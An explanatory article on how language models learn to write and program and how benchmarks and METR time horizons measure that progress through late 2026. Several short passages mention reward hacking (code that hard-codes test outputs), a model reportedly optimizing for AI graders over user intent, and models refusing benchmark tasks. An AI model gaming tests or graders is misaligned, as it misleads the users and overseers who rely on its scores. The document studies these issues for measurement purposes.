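# The rapid growth of language models' ability to write and program, and the difficulty of judging human-like output

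## Background on language models, writing and programming

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and then trained further to answer questions, write and act. The same models write essays, emails and software. In 2019, the best models could write a coherent paragraph but usually became incoherent soon after. By late 2026, they were completing programming jobs that take experts many hours and writing prose that readers often could not distinguish from a person's. Researchers have tracked this rise with automatically graded tests, timed comparisons with professionals, company records and reader studies. They disagree about what the results show, partly because people habitually infer someone's abilities from their writing, which may be less reliable when the writer is a machine.

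The same language model can write prose and program because source code is also text. Code appears on the web beside manuals, tutorials and forum answers, and a model can learn to continue it by the same procedure it uses to learn to continue prose.

### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of prose and code. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and training software cuts the text into them. The model uses the tokens so far to give a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability.

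Suppose a text runs "She filled the kettle and made a cup of", and the model puts 60% on "tea" and 20% on "coffee". If the next word is "tea", the penalty is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. If it is "coffee", the penalty is −ln(0.2), about 1.61. Now take a line of Python inside a function named `is_even`, which so far reads `return n % 2 ==`. A decent model might put 98% on `0`, for a penalty of 0.02. The average penalty over a text of N tokens is

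loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Researchers call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a collection of OpenAI's own code. If the logarithm is natural, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was roughly 37%.

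At first, a model can lower its loss by learning spelling and grammar. After that, it has to learn whatever regularities in the subject matter make the next token easier to guess, such as what the programmer named a variable forty lines earlier or which side of an argument the writer is on. Nobody designs these skills one at a time, and Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

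A pretrained language model is good at continuing text, but that does not always make it useful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions often appear in lists, as they do in exam papers.

### Training on human preferences

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) set out to fix this for GPT-3, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. Their method has three parts: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning (*InstructionCP*, 2024). Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, in this case good answers that people wrote to sample requests. Next, people compare answers from the model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language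 model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns a difference in scores into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 2-point lead in reward score for A corresponds to an 88% chance that a person picks A. Some later methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

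InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in its fine-tuning on human data. Human raters found its outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's and found that it followed explicit constraints more reliably. Human judgments were therefore used both to train the model and, in good part, to evaluate it. They may be the best signal available for prose, but they can also reward whatever sways a reader during a quick comparison, which includes clarity but also polish, confidence and sometimes length.

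### Training on tasks that a program can check

Programming offers a different signal. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. Three tests might be:

| Input | Correct result | Result of `sorted(xs)[-2]` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 4] | 4 | 5 |
| [7] | None | error |

The one-liner in the last column sorts the list and takes the second-to-last item. It looks competent, and many people would write it, but it fails two of the three tests. A computer can run the tests in a fraction of a second, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A version that first removes duplicates and checks the length passes all three.

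A program can check whether an attempt at a coding task succeeded by running tests, so reinforcement learning on these tasks can do without human raters. Suppose the model writes sixteen attempts and four pass every test. One common recipe gives each pass a 1 and each failure a 0, then subtracts the average of 0.25. It then changes the model's parameters to make the four passing attempts more likely (with a weight of 0.75 each) and the twelve failures less likely (0.25 each). Developers can repeat this across huge numbers of problems, given enough computing time.

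If a language model writes a 600-word essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars, a program can count the words and check the spelling, but it has no comparable way to decide whether the argument holds up or whether the anecdote in the second paragraph belongs there. An editor can judge that, but it takes several minutes per essay, and another editor may disagree. Developers can have another language model grade the essays, which is fast, but the scores are only as good as that model's judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in his review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that the model seems very good at optimizing for what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted.

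Tests have the same weakness in a milder form. A function that returns 2, 4 and `None` for the three lists in the table, whatever else it does, would pass every test and could still be worthless. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task. The tests also don't show whether the code is readable or whether anyone needed the function. Some aspects of programming are therefore as hard to mark as an essay, and some writing tasks, such as a summary under 100 words that mentions all five dates, can be partly checked. But far more of programming can be checked, which makes a large difference to how developers train the two skills.

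Whether output can be checked automatically also affects how progress is measured. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The same sort of program scores code during training and on a benchmark afterwards, whereas every measurement of essays needs readers or a substitute for them. The research organisation Epoch AI writes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that correctness in programming and mathematics is easy to verify automatically, which makes both natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that tasks that are harder to verify may not have improved as quickly. Rapid improvement on code benchmarks is therefore not enough to show that models are improving as quickly at everything else.

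### From GPT-2 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Pachocki calls it arguably the first model that could consistently produce coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Neither was mainly a programming tool, and Pachocki warns that their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on.

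In 2021 OpenAI fine-tuned a GPT model on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and named it Codex. Codex powered the first version of Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a fluent conversational model with preference training, to the general public. It could both draft a letter and debug a script.

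In 2023, GPT-4 could work through problems step by step in writing well enough to improve its answers. OpenAI and others then trained models specifically to do this, and in 2024 released the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI cautions that the term "reasoning model" covers several changes made within a few months: more computing time per answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the written reasoning itself. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these changes.

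People also disagree about where the ability comes from. Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of new capabilities, and the later steps as ways to draw them out. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity, OpenAI's own measure of pretraining, barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between those models came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning, though he notes a concern that a change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens may distort the comparison. Pachocki grants that written reasoning raises capabilities drastically without changing perplexity. The two views are compatible if pretraining determines most of what a model could do and later training determines how much of that ability it shows. Either way, much of the visible progress came from later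 training, where checkable tasks have the advantage.

Coding agents spread in 2025. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for editing files and running code. Where a chatbot would write a function and stop, an agent asked to fix a bug can open the relevant files, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again, perhaps dozens of times. Anthropic's Claude Code and a new OpenAI product that reused the name Codex both work this way.

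Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic claims on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the model can work for days on loosely defined engineering tasks, test its own code as it goes and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Google added Gemini 4 Carbon, which it pitches at long and difficult projects, and the faster Gemini 4 Neon (*The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026). In early December, Mowshowitz still described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, but said he mostly kept using Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5.

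### Looking human, being good, and showing an ability

People who argue about what language models can do often fail to distinguish whether the output looks human, whether it is good, and whether it shows a general ability that would hold up on other tasks.

The small function from earlier shows that human-like style, correctness and general ability are separate qualities. `sorted(xs)[-2]` looks like something a hurried programmer would type, but it is wrong. A correct version might have so many comments and safety checks that any programmer would guess a machine wrote it. Even a correct version in natural style shows little about how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem, since beginners' tutorials are full of close variants of this exercise and the model may have reproduced one. The same distinctions apply to prose. A condolence note can pass for a friend's and still be trite, and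 a fine sonnet is weak evidence that its author could write a coherent novel.

Each question also requires different evidence. To test whether text looks human, researchers ask judges to guess whether a person or a model wrote it. To test whether it is good, they run it if it is code, or ask readers who don't know its origin to rate it. To test for a general ability, they need results from many tasks, preferably new ones.

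Popular rankings can blur the difference between how much people like a model's output and how far its skill extends. On the Arena website, users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote which. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly account of the results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in the overall ranking for 23–29 November and Claude Fable 5.2 first in the separate ranking for web interfaces. The site notes that the votes record users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability. The rankings are a useful measure of what people like, but they do not settle the extent of the winning model's skill.

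When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine with the breadth of human ability, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. Reactions to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, show why they might hesitate. Among those that Mowshowitz collected, one user reported that it had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with another model, while the staff of Every, a media and software company that tests new models on its own work, called it a real step back for writing. These are anecdotes, but they do not contradict each other, because these systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others that people would expect to be no harder.

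### Capability and performance

A system's capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, while its performance is what it did in a given test. A good student with a fever may fail an exam, but the gap between capability and performance can be very wide for language models, because their performance also depends on the wording of the request, the tools available, the number of attempts and how much computing time the tester pays for.

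Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, show unusually clearly how much a model's result can depend on its harness, the software that connects it to the puzzles. Mowshowitz reproduces the organisers' published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 70.3% with their standard harness and 100.0% with one adapted to the developer's own features. Someone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model could not solve nearly a third of the benchmark.

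Restrictive test conditions might also hide progress over time. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found a speed-up in three. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such constraints, but adds that a speed-up could have gone unnoticed because there were few early results to compare with. The lack of a measured speed-up could also mean that models' underlying skill had not improved any faster, or that the test gave them little opportunity to show it.

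Developers sometimes deliberately limit what a public model will do. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic offers Fable to the public with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. In most of the company's applications, when the cybersecurity safeguard flags a request to Fable, the system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who sent Fable a hard security problem and got a poor answer might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8.

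## Automatically graded programming tests

Most published claims about how fast language models have improved at programming are based on benchmarks that a computer grades by running the code. These benchmarks keep becoming too easy for the best models, and some of the best known turned out to contain serious mistakes.

### From prompt to score

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for these tests in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems they built to measure Codex. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. One docstring asks for the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and gives `[5, 8, 7, 1]` → 12 as an example. The benchmark's software cuts the output off if the model starts on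 another function, then runs the code against tests that were not in the prompt, an average of 7.7 per problem. The function counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Because machine-written code is unpredictable, the researchers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from damaging the computer or reaching the network.

Earlier evaluations had mostly scored a model's code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues checked one such measure, BLEU, on Codex's answers and found that it was a poor indicator of whether the code worked, since wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

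A model seldom gives the same answer twice, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Testers therefore have to decide how many attempts to allow. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. To estimate it for one problem, a tester collects n attempts, counts the c that pass, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

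Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 pass. For k = 1, the result is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

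Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. GPT-3 solved none. Three sample problems in the paper help explain the increase from one attempt to 100. A single attempt by Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing them, respectively. Even at 0.005, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success.

A high pass@100 is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt works. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that they had fine-tuned further on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average token log-probability, which doesn't require tests, it solved 44.5%.

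Scores on HumanEval rose quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a fine-tuned version of Meta's Code Llama at 69.5% with one attempt, and another Code Llama model at 94.1% with 100 attempts. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. HumanEval was approaching saturation within about two years, and it tested only short, self-contained functions, which are a small part of what programmers write.

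### Fixing bugs in real projects

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023 to test something closer to a programmer's job. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request from GitHub and the project's code from before the developers addressed it. The model has to change the existing files to resolve the request. The benchmark's software applies these changes, called a patch, and runs the tests the developers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests that should still pass. Claude 2, the best model in the original evaluation, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

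Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to have professional programmers screen the tasks, and kept 500 that seemed fair. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set, called SWE-bench Verified. The same model had scored about half that on the original benchmark, so the difference came from the choice of tasks. By 2026 the best scores on Verified were close to 100%.

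In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a bug report might ask for a clearer error message, while the hidden test accepts only the exact wording the project's developers chose. Such tests lower scores, because a model can fix the bug and get no credit.

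The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. This contamination raises scores because a model may reproduce a memorized fix for a problem it could not otherwise solve. It is hard to avoid when the tasks and their solutions are on a public website from which developers collect training data.

The two flaws probably interact. At least 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests, so a model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%. To get close to 100%, a model has to pass many tests that reject some correct solutions. It might do this by luck or by guessing a project's conventions, but it is much easier for a model that has seen the original fix. Gains above about 84% on Verified are therefore poor evidence of better programming skill.

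Many developers moved to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, while Verified's tasks are all in Python, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and judged about 30% of its tasks broken.

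If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, assuming that both figures refer to the same set of tasks, so "broken" can't simply mean "too hard". Scores are too low when a request leaves out something the tests require or when a test accepts only one particular solution, and too high when a test checks only half of what the request asked for.

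These flaws make any single score hard to trust, but they do less damage to comparisons over time. A faulty test is equally faulty for a model from 2024 and one from 2026, so it cannot by itself produce a large rise in scores. Contamination can produce such a rise, because newer models train on newer copies of the web, which may include the test problems. The best way to check whether the rise is real is therefore to use problems that no model could have seen.

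### Programming contests

Contests provide such problems, because organisers write new ones for each event and keep them secret until it starts. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 within the same time limit, 11 on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth.

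Memorised answers can hardly explain the ICPC result, although the models had certainly trained on older contest problems and could reuse the techniques. The result is strong evidence that by late 2025 the models could devise and write difficult algorithms. But a contest problem comes with a complete and precise specification, and its solution is a short program that nobody has to maintain. Someone fixing a bug in a large project may spend most of the time finding out where the fault is and what the code was meant to do, which the contest barely tests.

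### The hardest current suites

In Terminal-Bench, an AI agent receives a job and a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and can use any method to complete the job. Epoch AI explains that in an early version of the benchmark, a person had checked a sample solution for each task, but software graded the agent's work by running tests on it.

According to *Agentic Coding*, a page by Snorkel AI, which sells training data, the first version dates from May 2025 and has 80 tasks, and the second dates from November 2025 and has 89. The table shows the leading results on the three versions that followed.

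| Version | Leading model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.4% |
| 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% |
| 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6% |

Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code both times, scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0. The score fell because version 3.0 replaced many saturated tasks with harder ones from a wider range of work. The new version has 74 tasks in seven domains.

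The rise from 34.4% to 70.6% reflects both newer models and changes to the test, in unknown proportions, so it should not be read as a doubling of ability. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's creators removed saturated tasks, which lowers scores. They also repaired faulty tasks and adjusted the limits on time, memory and processing power so that agents would run out less often, which raises scores. The 70.6% comes from AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a price comparison that listed scores for 21 models on 24 November. This version has only 66 tasks, so each is worth 1.5 percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

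Scores also depend on the agent software. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own agent. That gap is wider than the one between the two leading models.

Terminal-Bench is public, so its tasks can end up in models' training data. The task files contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can use to filter the files out. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. The string only keeps the tasks out of training data if developers filter for it and people who copy the tasks elsewhere copy the string too.

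Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to improve grading as well as difficulty. People who maintain software projects choose the tasks from their own projects. The instructions are shorter than usual, and the agent has to work out what the maintainer wants from the surrounding code. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* claims 81% fewer wrongly graded answers than other leading benchmarks. This is the company's estimate of its own product, though the audits of SWE-bench suggest there was plenty of room for improvement.

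Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how the main set of 100 tasks is scored. Each attempt gets a weighted score on a list of criteria, but it gets zero if it fails a criterion marked as a blocker or if the agent looked up the solution online. The final figure averages five attempts, which is much stricter than pass@5. If two attempts are perfect and three fail a blocker, the average is 40%, while pass@5 would be 100%. The average is more relevant to someone who gives an agent a job only once.

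Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to FrontierCode 2.0. OpenAI included results on this version in the benchmark charts it released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that in most of those charts, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models have similar top scores, but OpenAI's reach any given score at a much lower price. He adds that companies choose such charts to flatter their own models.

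FrontierSWE has longer tasks. Its second version gives an agent up to 20 hours per task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, and scores each task from 0 to 100%. Partial credit makes sense for tasks this long, because an agent might complete most of the work and still fail a strict test.

### Joining many tests into one scale

No single benchmark spans the whole period. HumanEval is no longer useful for comparing the best models, and the models of 2021 would presumably have scored zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the overlaps between benchmarks to cover the whole period.

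The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, and predicts the score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Software then adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses until the predictions fit the published scores as closely as possible. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

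Take two invented benchmarks with a steepness of 0.15 and difficulties of 120 and 150. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model's ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 82% | 5% |
| 150 | 99% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 82% |

The two stronger models score nearly the same on the easier benchmark but further apart on the harder one. Epoch AI uses the scores of models tested on both benchmarks to measure how much harder the second is. It can then place models tested on only one of them on the same scale.

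Epoch AI estimated that the top ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. A later estimate puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data and checking how well each predicted later scores. For the ECI and two other measures that showed a speed-up, the best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well on individual measures, so it is unclear whether progress jumped to a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

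The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. If the answers to several of them were in a model's training data, its score will overstate its ability. Points on the scale also have no fixed meaning outside it, so 15-point gains in two successive years do not necessarily represent the same increase in usefulness.

### METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining this and other internal data and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

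Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an estimate of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

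METR judged more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the speed-up, roughly 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees estimated their own productivity at around 12 times its normal level, but METR considered this very weak evidence because they were answering quick polls on Slack, and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company to the same degree.

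METR also listed reasons why the index might exaggerate the change. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence behind METR's careful estimate of 1.9, so they have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and removed most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but depends on them for access.

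OpenAI's data point to a smaller change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes the company's own version of the index. The best models have gained 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. This is 17% more than Epoch AI's 14 points a year. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's data as richer than METR's public report and the increase as small. The three versions of the index cover different models and periods, so Anthropic may really have sped up more than OpenAI, or the choice of tests may explain some of the gap. Either way, a near doubling at one company is weak evidence of a doubling across the industry.

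### What a passed test shows about code

A program that passes its tests gives the right results for the inputs that someone thought to try, but those tests can easily miss an ordinary mistake. For example, one HumanEval problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and the lists in its three published examples contain only positive numbers. A JavaScript version that identifies odd numbers with `x % 2 === 1` would pass all three but leave −3 out of every sum, because −3 % 2 is −1 in JavaScript.

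The number of tests matters as well. A program that is wrong for one input in twenty will pass eight randomly chosen tests about two-thirds of the time. Good testers do better than chance because they try empty lists, negative numbers and other likely trouble spots, but they can miss the ones they don't think of. Ordinary tests check only results, so they can also pass code that is slow or insecure, and a project's maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test.

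A failed test is also ambiguous, because the code may be wrong or the test may be one of the faulty ones OpenAI found. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors in agents' runs come from models refusing a task or exceeding the output length limit, and neither shows that the model was unable to write the program.

Even a reliable score measures performance only on tasks that someone has already specified. Epoch AI rates GPT-6.2 Astra equal to Claude Fable on the ECI, but staff at Every, who tried Astra on their own projects, found that it stopped too soon when asked to build something from start to finish. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes considers Astra as intelligent as the leading Claude models at coding, but "worse in judgement".

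## Programming tasks timed against human experts

A score of 70% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives little idea of how hard the solved tasks were. In March 2025 METR introduced a measure in more familiar units, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The best models' time horizons rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. The rise is very steep under any method of calculation, but the figures for individual recent models are far less certain than METR's chart suggests.

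### From timed people to a curve

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks: 66 short software tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and 5 from RE-Bench, which tests research engineering. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses looking up a fact on Google as an example of the kind of task that takes a person four minutes. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, describes a much longer task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. It took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

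To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience and asks them to finish it as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If three people need 1, 2 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 6.3 hours and the geometric mean is 3.2.

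METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Most of these estimates are for the kind of task now used to test the best models. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR then runs the model on each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't affect the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a five-hour horizon normally works for less than five hours.

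Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the steepness, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a five-hour horizon and an illustrative β of 0.6, the curve gives:

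| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 23% |

To get the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 1/4, which means that β(log2 h − log2 t) = ln 4, and therefore

t = h · 2^(−ln 4 / β)

When β is 0.6, ln 4 / β is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon halved about 2.3 times, or about a fifth as long.

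Measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are often this large or larger. LessWrong user tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that on METR's original suite of 170 tasks, GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concludes from this that Opus 4.5 is mainly strong on longer tasks. That may be true, but a few unexpected failures on easy tasks could also widen the gap, because they flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and tends to raise the 50% horizon for a strong model.

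### What half the time means

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the model solves every two-hour task half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR found that GPT-5 falls between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

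A model's repeated attempts at a task agree with each other much more often than the fitted curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each attempt were an independent draw from the curve, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. A model that has failed a task five times is therefore quite likely to fail it a sixth, so trying again will often not help.

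Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses METR's individual runs, 41,629 on the original suite and 24,008 on the larger one. It argues that a time-horizon curve cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a task, but that repeated runs of the same task can. This matters for planning because splitting a job and checking each part should help a lot if an agent has a small chance of going wrong at every step, but won't help if there is one step it can't do at all.

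A common objection is that 50% is a low bar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that the chart doesn't address it. Under the formula, a model with a five-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would have a 95% horizon of about 10 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 90 seconds. Those two numbers are only rough guides, because they depend on the exact shape of the curve where METR is least able to check it. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other. If so, Marcus's objection is a good reason not to hand a model a five-hour job unsupervised, but it does little to undermine the claim that models are improving quickly.

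### The series and its doubling times

On the original suite, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds, GPT-3 of 9 seconds and GPT-3.5 of 36 seconds. METR did not test these models again on the larger suite, which gives the following values for some of their successors:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
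| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |

The first four values date from January 2026, before METR corrected an error in its method. The last value includes the correction. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

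METR gets the intervals by drawing random samples of its tasks and runs, refitting the curve to each sample, and measuring how much the result varies. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval for Opus 4.6 whose upper end is 13 times its lower end, so METR's data are compatible with Opus 4.6 being no better than Opus 4.5 on this measure, or several doublings ahead. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

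The doubling time comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the best horizons against the models' release dates. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about 7 months. In January 2026 METR compared the trends on its old and new suites:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old values for the earliest models) |
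| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

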